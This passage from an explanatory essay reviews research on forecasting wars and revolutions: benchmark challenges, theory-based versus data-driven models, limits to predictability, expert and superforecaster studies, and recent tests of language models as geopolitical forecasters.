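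The organisers added conflictology after the challenge had started, so the teams had not been trying to beat it, although one team, Drauz and Becker, had already based its entry on the same idea. The February 2025 ranking is also only provisional evidence, because it covered about the first half of the forecast period. The organisers planned to publish a full evaluation in autumn 2025, with an independent committee assessing the entries. PRIO's report of February 2026 says the challenge is over and directs readers to an online leaderboard, but it doesn't name a winner.

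### Why continuing wars are easier to forecast

A model can have an excellent overall score without foreseeing any of the changes that people most want to know about. Suppose 20 of 160 countries are at war. The next year, 18 of them are still at war, two are at peace, and war has broken out in three of the other 140. Someone who predicted that every country would stay as it was would be right about 155 of the 160, or 97%, but would miss the three wars that began and the two that ended.

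Once a war has started, forecasters can also observe much of what they need to know. The rebels have shown that they have weapons and are willing to fight, and the government has shown that it can't easily defeat them. In a peaceful country, forecasters have to guess these things, and people may have good reasons to hide them, as Kuran argued.

The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting conflict in previously peaceful countries the "hard problem". Conflictology can't solve it, because it gives a zero chance of deaths next month in any country that has had no conflict deaths for 12 months. Mueller and Rauh looked for earlier signs in the news. They used a computer to sort millions of newspaper articles by topic, then estimated each country's risk from the topics and its history of conflict. The topics were most useful when their effect on the estimate could vary with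 that history, because the same news may mean different things in a country that had a war five years ago and in one that has been peaceful for decades. Their team also entered a model of this kind in the 2023/24 challenge, and it too ranked behind conflictology in February 2025.

Schincariol (2026), in *The geometry of conflict*, estimates that about 10% of conflict deaths in Africa and the Middle East occurred outside the zones that had seen fighting in the previous 12 months. A model that uses only past violence can't predict these deaths. Predicting zero deaths in such places still gives the lowest average error, because outbreaks are so rare that false alarms add more error than occasional correct predictions remove. Schincariol suggests scoring forecasts inside and outside recent conflict zones separately, with a large reward for predicting an onset. This seems sensible if the score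 also penalises false alarms.

### Do newer models do better?

Schincariol's own model, ShapeFinder, finds past conflicts that spread across the map in a similar way to a current one and forecasts that the current one will develop as they did. Schincariol tested it on four six-month periods in 2022 and 2023, using only data from before each period. Although many differences were tiny, it was more accurate than VIEWS in 62% of grid cells. In the first half of 2023, for instance, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 cells around the border between Kenya and Somalia. ShapeFinder predicted this for eight cells, and it happened in seven.

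VIEWS had made its forecasts before the events, while Schincariol designed this version of ShapeFinder afterwards. Schincariol also points out that the designers of VIEWS built it to forecast up to 36 months ahead, so it might do better if they optimised it for six. Most of ShapeFinder's advantage came from conflicts where VIEWS had predicted too many deaths. When deaths more than tripled, both models predicted far too few.

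*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested a neural network on the 12 months from August 2024 to July 2025. At the country level, the network had a smaller error than VIEWS in every month, ranging from 105 to 404 deaths, compared with 248 to 726 for VIEWS. For grid cells, the network was more accurate in ten months, and VIEWS was very slightly more accurate in the other two.

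This is a large improvement, but a few wars may account for most of it. Iacus and colleagues squared each error, averaged the squares over 191 countries and took the square root. The error for VIEWS in the first month was 282. Missing by 3,900 deaths in one country would produce an error that large, even if the forecasts for the other 190 were exactly right. Ukraine alone had almost 4,800 deaths a month during the test. The comparison may also be unfair to VIEWS, because it mainly forecasts conflicts that involve a government, while Iacus and colleagues counted all organised violence, including gang wars in Mexico.

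Neither study compared its model with conflictology, a benchmark that simply summarizes the past year. In February 2025, conflictology was ahead of every entry in the 2023/24 challenge, so beating VIEWS isn't enough to show that a new model is better than this benchmark.

### Does theory help?

The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin argued in 2003 that civil wars start where conditions favour rebels, for example in poor countries with weak governments, large populations and mountains to hide in. Goldstone and colleagues compared a model based on these ideas with their own Task Force model. The Fearon and Laitin model correctly classified 71% of onsets, and the Task Force model 82%. But Goldstone and colleagues had chosen variables that predicted these same cases well, whereas Fearon and Laitin were trying to explain civil war. A country's mountains may help to explain why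 rebels survive there, but they can't be used to predict when a war will begin, because they were also there in the peaceful years.

Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis (2020) used theories of escalation to forecast civil wars one month or six months ahead. In these theories, governments and their opponents respond to each other's demands, repression and violence. Blair and Sambanis measured these interactions using computer-coded news reports. They found that a small model based on theory did better than models with many more variables and no theory behind them, and better than models based on structural conditions.

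Andreas Beger, Richard Morgan and Michael Ward (2021) re-analysed the data and reached the opposite conclusion. Both sides mainly compared models by the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where war began than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. When there are few wars, the curve rises in a few large steps, which Blair and Sambanis had smoothed by fitting a standard mathematical curve. Beger and colleagues found that the theory-based model ranked first only because of this smoothing. When they used the unsmoothed curves and corrected what they considered other mistakes, several of the models without theory did better. Blair and Sambanis replied that their model was at least as good as the others on a range of measures.

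If smoothing a curve changes which model performs best, the difference between the models is probably small. The result is still respectable for the theory, because its model used far fewer variables than some of its rivals. But it doesn't show that theory improves forecasts. Data on more civil wars would settle the question better than more analysis of the same ones.

Newer work mostly favours models without theory, at least for short-term forecasts. Iacus and colleagues found that slowly changing structural conditions add little to forecasts up to a year ahead once the model includes data on recent violence. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents HydraNet, a model that uses only the times and places of past violence. HydraNet identified where violence would occur better than the 2020 version of VIEWS, which also used political and economic data.

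Structural conditions may still matter. Poverty and bad government may have caused the violence that these models use as data, in which case recent violence already reflects their effects. Past violence would then predict further violence without explaining it, as a falling barometer predicts rain. In a country with no recent violence, forecasters need other data. For countries that weren't already in crisis, the Task Force model used only slow-moving conditions, and it still put most of the onsets between 1995 and 2004 in the riskiest fifth. A theory of political change could therefore show its value by forecasting first outbreaks in peaceful countries several years ahead, where a benchmark based on the last 12 months doesn't help.

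## How far ahead can political change be foreseen at all?

Even good forecasters fail to foresee many wars and revolutions. In *Conflict forecasting and its limits*, Chadefaux (2017) asks whether such errors come from weak models, data and assumptions, or whether some aspects of conflict will always be unpredictable. In the first case, better theories and data will let us foresee revolutions further ahead. But if revolutions are like the decay of a radioactive atom, whose timing we could not predict however much we learned, the best possible forecast is a probability.

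### Small differences and early accidents

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz repeated part of a computer simulation of the weather, but rounded one starting value from 0.506127 to 0.506. The results matched the first run for a while and then became completely different, even though the equations involved no chance. Scientists call this sensitivity to initial conditions.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. The forecast then stays useful for

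2 × log₂(largest acceptable error / initial error) days.

If the first measurements are wrong by 0.1 degrees and we can accept an error of 3.2 degrees, we can forecast ten days ahead. Measurements ten times as precise would add less than seven days, and so would another tenfold improvement. Better data therefore help, but each extra week requires a very large gain in precision.

Nobody has measured how fast forecasting errors grow in politics, and some probably shrink. If Mohamed Bouazizi hadn't set himself on fire in December 2010, Tunisia might have stayed quiet for another ten years, or a different death might have started the same uprising a month later. In the second case, a forecaster who knew nothing about Bouazizi would have been wrong only about the month.

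Early accidents have lasting effects when each step makes another in the same direction more likely, which social scientists call path dependence. In a simple example, an urn starts with one red ball and one blue one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Before the first draw, even someone who knows the rules can give red only a 50% chance of ending up in the majority. If eight of the first ten draws are red, that chance rises to 97%.

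New parties and rebel movements may grow like this if people join the side their friends have joined. A forecaster could then predict very little before the contest began but a great deal soon afterwards, which may be one reason continuing wars are easier to forecast than new ones.

The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this with music in 2006. They randomly assigned more than 14,000 people to nine groups and let them listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. In eight of the groups, people saw how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song, while in the ninth nobody saw what others had chosen. One song came 26th in the ninth group, but first in one of the other groups and 40th in another.

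Quality still mattered, because the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. If politics works the same way, a forecaster may be able to rule out the weakest contenders for power without being able to pick the winner. But researchers can't run a revolution eight times, so they don't know how much of its outcome depended on early luck. *Predictive Analysis for Social Processes I* (2009) counts regime collapses among the social events that people rarely anticipate. It recommends assessing whether a process is predictable at all before looking for observable features that help to predict it.

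### Hayek on patterns and events

In *The Pretence of Knowledge*, the economist Hayek (1974) argued that social scientists can usually predict only patterns, not individual events, because outcomes in a structure of "organised complexity" depend on how the parts are connected as well as on what they are like. For example, a tenth of the soldiers in each of two armies might be ready to mutiny, scattered across every regiment in one army but all guarding the palace in the other. A survey that reports only the percentage would give the same result for both.

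Hayek thought prediction was difficult mainly because the particular facts are spread among huge numbers of people and no observer can collect them, rather than because theory was lacking. With all the facts, a computer could work out the prediction fairly easily. He compared this to a ball game between players of roughly equal skill, whose result we might predict if we knew such things as each player's state of attention. Scheall, in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, calls the lack of facts a data problem and argues that Hayek's position also implies a separate theory problem, since complete data would be of little use to someone whose model was wrong.

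A pattern prediction describes some general features of what will happen but not the details. A political scientist might predict that partial democracies with polarised parties will break down more often than other countries, without saying which ones or when. Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science* notes that Hayek considered such predictions testable. But they can be too loose to tell rival theories apart. For example, Hayek warned in a lecture that the inflationary policies of the time were likely to make large-scale unemployment inevitable later. American unemployment reached almost 11% in 1982, but the economists he was criticising could attribute this to the very high interest rates that the central bank had set to stop inflation.

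Some predictions of patterns can be very exact. A commentary on Hayek's earlier essay *The theory of complex phenomena* points out that scientists who study chaotic systems predict the conditions under which a system becomes chaotic, not its precise long-run course, and that they can check these predictions. The political equivalent would be a forecast that a government has reached the point where a small shock could bring it down. Kuran hoped to measure this as revolutionary potential.

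Hayek's argument is convincing when applied to specific predictions, such as the date of a mutiny, but less so when applied to probabilities. He thought statistics about relative frequencies couldn't replace knowledge of the individual parts, but the Political Instability Task Force used four crude variables to identify the riskiest fifth of countries, where most of the later onsets of instability occurred. Such statistics can therefore be useful, even if they aren't enough for a specific prediction about any one country.

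### Modest expectations for conflict

Cederman and Weidmann's *Predicting armed conflict* (2017) raises similar doubts about predicting war. According to the University of Konstanz's summary, *Essay in Science on conflict prediction*, they argue that conflict is inherently hard to predict because world history is so complex and the data are limited in quality and availability. Prediction is possible, but only within a very limited scope. They particularly doubt that enough data and computing power will make theory unnecessary. An algorithm applied to social media may detect rising tension but still fail to predict where and when a war will start, because most tension doesn't lead to war.

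Of the two obstacles Cederman and Weidmann cite, complexity may be permanent, but researchers can improve poor data by sending people to count deaths or by opening archives. Their conclusion is reasonable for forecasts of the week and district in which fighting will begin, but too pessimistic for forecasts of which countries will be at war over the next several years.

In 2011, Håvard Hegre and colleagues made long-range predictions of armed conflict, and *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* compares them with what happened from 2010 to 2018. The predictions were reasonably accurate overall, though they were better for major conflicts than for minor ones and missed some important regional shifts. Part of their accuracy probably came from conflicts that were already under way in 2011, since many wars last for years.

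### Can anyone measure the limit?

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to find out how much of the remaining error is due to chance. They predicted how many times people on Twitter would pass on a message containing a link, a subject with far more data than any political scientist has. They used 852 million messages that 51 million users posted in February 2015, training their models on the first three weeks and testing them on the last.

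They measured success by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains:

R² = 1 − (variation left unexplained / total variation).

A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Models that used only the content of the messages scored below 0.05, even when they included how often people had shared the same link before. Adding basic facts about the user, such as follower count, raised the score to almost 0.2. Adding how widely others had shared the user's earlier messages raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the messages with the most complete data. Past sharing alone did nearly as well as all the variables together, so the researchers doubted that more data of the same kind would help much.

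A model can stop improving because it has reached the limit of what can be predicted or because nobody has thought of the right variable. Martin and colleagues therefore also built an artificial network of 7 million users, in which they knew exactly who had started each message and how contagious it was. They simulated 8 billion messages. Each user who received one passed it on to each contact with a fixed probability.

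| What the forecaster knows | R² |
| --- | --- |
| Everything about the start, and all messages are equally contagious | about 0.93 |
| Everything about the start, but contagiousness varies by 15% | 0.60 |
| Contagiousness only to within about 20%, all messages equal | about 0.80 |
| Contagiousness only to within about 30%, all messages equal | below 0.60 |

The second row is surprising, because the forecaster knows how contagious each message is. The probable explanation is that when contagiousness varies, a few messages are very contagious, and their reach is both large and erratic. The few messages that spread furthest account for much of the variation in reach, and nobody can predict exactly how far they will spread.

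Protests also spread from person to person, so there is some reason to expect that nobody will be able to forecast a protest's size accurately from its causes alone. But joining an illegal march can get someone killed, unlike forwarding a message, and governments and parties plan their moves, which Twitter users mostly don't. A forecaster of revolutions may also need to predict only whether a crowd will exceed a certain size, which can be easier than predicting how big it will be.

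The simulation has a deeper limitation. The researchers decided that each user would pass on a message at random, so some unpredictability was certain. In the real world, whether a particular person joins a protest may depend on facts that someone could discover. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, use this kind of reasoning against all claims to have found a ceiling. They divide the error in a forecast into four parts:

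- error because the model is wrong
- error because researchers measured the outcome badly
- error because they measured the causes badly or left some out
- error from randomness that no research could remove

Only the last part is irreducible. We can't measure it because we can never know that we have removed the other three. Yan and Rahal conclude that we should say only how predictable things are with current data and technology. By that standard, PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* goes slightly too far when it infers from a contest between conflict models that the inherent uncertainty of conflicts probably limits how well they can be predicted. The contest can't establish such a limit, because it shows only how well the entrants did.

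This is a good argument against declaring that revolutions will always be unpredictable. But it is no reason to expect better predictions, because the removable part of the error may be small. Yan and Rahal also accept that the random part of the error can depend on the question. It is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections later, and easier to predict whether someone will have a child than when.

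### A century to confirm a trend

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Clauset (2019) restates his 2018 analysis of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the intervals between wars looked like those of a random process with a constant rate. The sizes of the wars followed a power law, in which most wars are small and a very few are extremely large. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the probability of a war with x deaths was roughly proportional to x^−1.53.

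Many people think the world became more peaceful after 1945, but the small number of large wars since 1940 could be due to chance. Clauset defined large wars as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the deadliest quarter. There were 19 from 1823 to 1939 and only five from 1940 to 2003. At the average rate for the whole period, we would expect eight or nine in 64 years, and a constant rate would produce five or fewer in about 15% of such periods. But nobody chose the years after 1940 in advance, and when Clauset simulated the whole history with unchanging risks, 62% of the simulations contained a stretch at least as peaceful.

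Clauset then extended the simulations into the future. If large wars continue at the low rate seen since 1940, we will need about another hundred years to be confident that the underlying risk has fallen. Even with no large wars after 2003, we would reach that point only a few decades sooner. In an interview with Nautilus, he gives a range of 100 to 140 years, but adds that a model with information about who was fighting, where and why might shorten it.

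People have mistaken a quiet period for a trend before. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting research, quotes the English historian Henry Buckle, who wrote in the 1850s that wars had been growing less frequent for a very long time. Britain had just had almost forty years of peace, and both world wars were fought in the following century.

Clauset's result is compatible with a change in 1945, because large wars are so rare that the risk could have fallen considerably without the data showing it. Nuclear weapons may also have made the past a poor guide, by making war between great powers either much rarer or much deadlier. The result does show that counts of wars alone can't confirm a moderate change within one person's lifetime. It is also hard to tell whether revolutions have become more or less common in a particular country, since most countries have had only a few.

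A constant rate would also make some long-range forecasts possible. If a new war begins every 1.91 years on average, between two and nine wars should begin in about nine decades out of ten. Someone could make that forecast for the 2090s as easily as for the next decade, provided the rate stays the same, but it would not include which countries would fight. Clauset draws the same distinction as Hayek when he writes, in a quotation on the website of the University of Colorado Boulder (2018), that human agency plays a critical role in particular wars but has less effect on the long-term behaviour of the whole system.

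Even if we know that a war will begin, we know little about how bad it will be. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, studied how annual deaths changed in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. In each further year of fighting, there was about a 10% chance that annual deaths would at least double and a 1% chance that they would increase at least tenfold. When they applied these rates to imaginary civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, most forecasts fell between 1,000 and 1,000,000 deaths. Their model treats all civil wars alike apart from their initial size, so specialists who know the armies involved might narrow this range.

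### How far ahead can people see?

Experts can use knowledge that no model includes, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether this helps. From the mid-1980s to 2003, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible answers, for example that a country's political freedom would increase, decrease or stay about the same. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

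The average expert did about as well as someone who gave all three answers the same probability. Simple rules, such as predicting that recent trends would continue, did better. Specialists were no more accurate than well-informed people from other fields. About 15% of the outcomes that experts called impossible happened anyway. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

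He also found that experts who explained everything by one big idea forecast worse than those who combined several, especially in long-range forecasts about their own subject. This counts against the hope that a single theory will predict politics. But the experts applied their theories by intuition, so the finding doesn't test the theories themselves. A theorist who calculated a probability from a published formula might have done better or worse.

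The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, produced much more encouraging results. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament of about 500 questions on world affairs, such as whether a leader would lose office before a certain date. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities and updated them as news came in. Good Judgment's combined forecasts beat those of the agency's control group by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

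The project put the most accurate 2% of its volunteers into teams and called them superforecasters. About 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next, so they weren't simply lucky. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants' forecasts 100 days ahead. Most of them had no special training in politics. They looked for base rates, changed their minds in small steps and combined information from many sources, none of which required a theory of political change.

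The tournament covered questions that mostly had answers within a year, so it doesn't contradict Tetlock's finding about five years. How quickly foresight fades should also depend on how quickly the subject changes. Suppose a country is either a democracy or an autocracy, with the same chance of switching in each direction every year. The table shows how often a forecast that it will be of the same type as today would be correct:

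| Years ahead | 5% chance of switching each year | 1% chance of switching each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 80% | 95% |
| 10 | 67% | 91% |
| 25 | 54% | 80% |

In the fast-changing country, knowing today's government barely helps predict the one in 25 years. In the slow-changing country, a forecast based only on today's government is still right four times out of five. That accuracy is impressive, but it requires no understanding of what causes the switches.

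Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski, Ville Satopää and Kevin Chen (2023) tested whether experts can do better than this with slow-moving variables. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists had estimated the risk of certain changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than the generalists did, but not changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over longer time spans on topics where expertise hadn't helped in the shorter forecasts.

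A likely reason for the difference is that a nuclear programme takes years and leaves traces, such as reactors and equipment purchases, while a border can move within weeks of a government's collapse. If so, some political changes are foreseeable over decades because someone has to prepare for them. But the comparison depends on very few events. The researchers calculated that the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if a nuclear war had occurred.

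Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2023) asked social scientists to predict changes that they study, including changes in political polarisation, ideological preferences and racial bias in the United States. In May 2020, 86 teams received past data and forecast each of the next twelve months. Six months later, 120 teams made forecasts from newer data. On average, the teams were no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public or simple statistical models, such as the historical average or a straight trend line. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject or used simpler models.

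The pandemic made 2020 unusual, but a good theory of social change should be most useful in unusual conditions. The study is still only weak evidence about revolutions, because it covered monthly averages of attitudes, which change slowly and leave little for a theory to add. A single year may also include none of the turning points where, as Doran noted, trend lines fail.

### Language models as forecasters

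Language models offer a different kind of evidence. Their training text includes most theories of politics, but users normally give them a question and some news rather than a theory to apply. Between January and May 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared language-model bots with ten of its best human forecasters on 99 questions, which covered politics and international affairs among many other topics. The human team beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points per question, which could easily be due to chance. On a yes-or-no question, that is like giving the correct answer a probability of 50.6% instead of 50%. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points, which is like giving it 61% instead of 50%.

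Individually, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot. The humans also had three days to make their forecasts, and the bots made theirs at the end of that period, so the bots may sometimes have seen later news. Even so, the models have caught up quickly, and most of the leading bots used versions of GPT-5 that newer models may already surpass. A system can therefore foresee events a few months ahead about as well as the best people by reading widely and estimating probabilities. The two groups may perform similarly because both are close to a limit, or because they read the same news.

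Access to recent news seems to matter a great deal. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models only the wording of prediction-market questions. On questions settled after its training, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183, which is 15% better than the 0.216 from always forecasting the base rate. Only 34 of these questions concerned geopolitics, too few to show whether geopolitics is harder to foresee than other subjects.

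Older models did badly on armed conflict when they had even less information. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, gave them a country and a 30-day period and asked whether deaths would rise at least 30% above their recent level. Llama 3.3 predicted such a rise in all 210 cases from seven countries that the English-language media rarely cover, and was right about a quarter of the time. GPT-4o predicted none in 120 cases from four heavily covered countries, so it missed all five escalations, including Israel's in October 2023. A simple regression on recent violence did better overall. The regression had data that the models lacked, but when Nemkova gave the models recent counts of violent events, their overall results got worse.

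A war that began after the models were trained provided a harder test. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, picked 11 moments in the first days of the Middle East war that started on 28 February 2026. For each moment, they gave newer models the news published by then, and they asked for probabilities on a total of 42 questions. The day before the first strikes, the models' answers generally described the crisis as moving towards open war. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash also gave considerable weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer was that the American build-up had gone too far for diplomacy to remain the main strategy. The models were more reliable on shipping and energy than on politics with many actors, and at first they predicted that the war would be contained quickly.

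The researchers didn't intend this as a strict test of accuracy, and the answers may reflect some later news. One answer they quote for 28 February mentions Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as supreme leader, which their timeline dates to 3 March. They also chose the moments and wrote the questions after the war had begun. A model asked whether Iran might disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz gets a hint that shipping could matter, while a forecaster in January would have had to think of that question without help.
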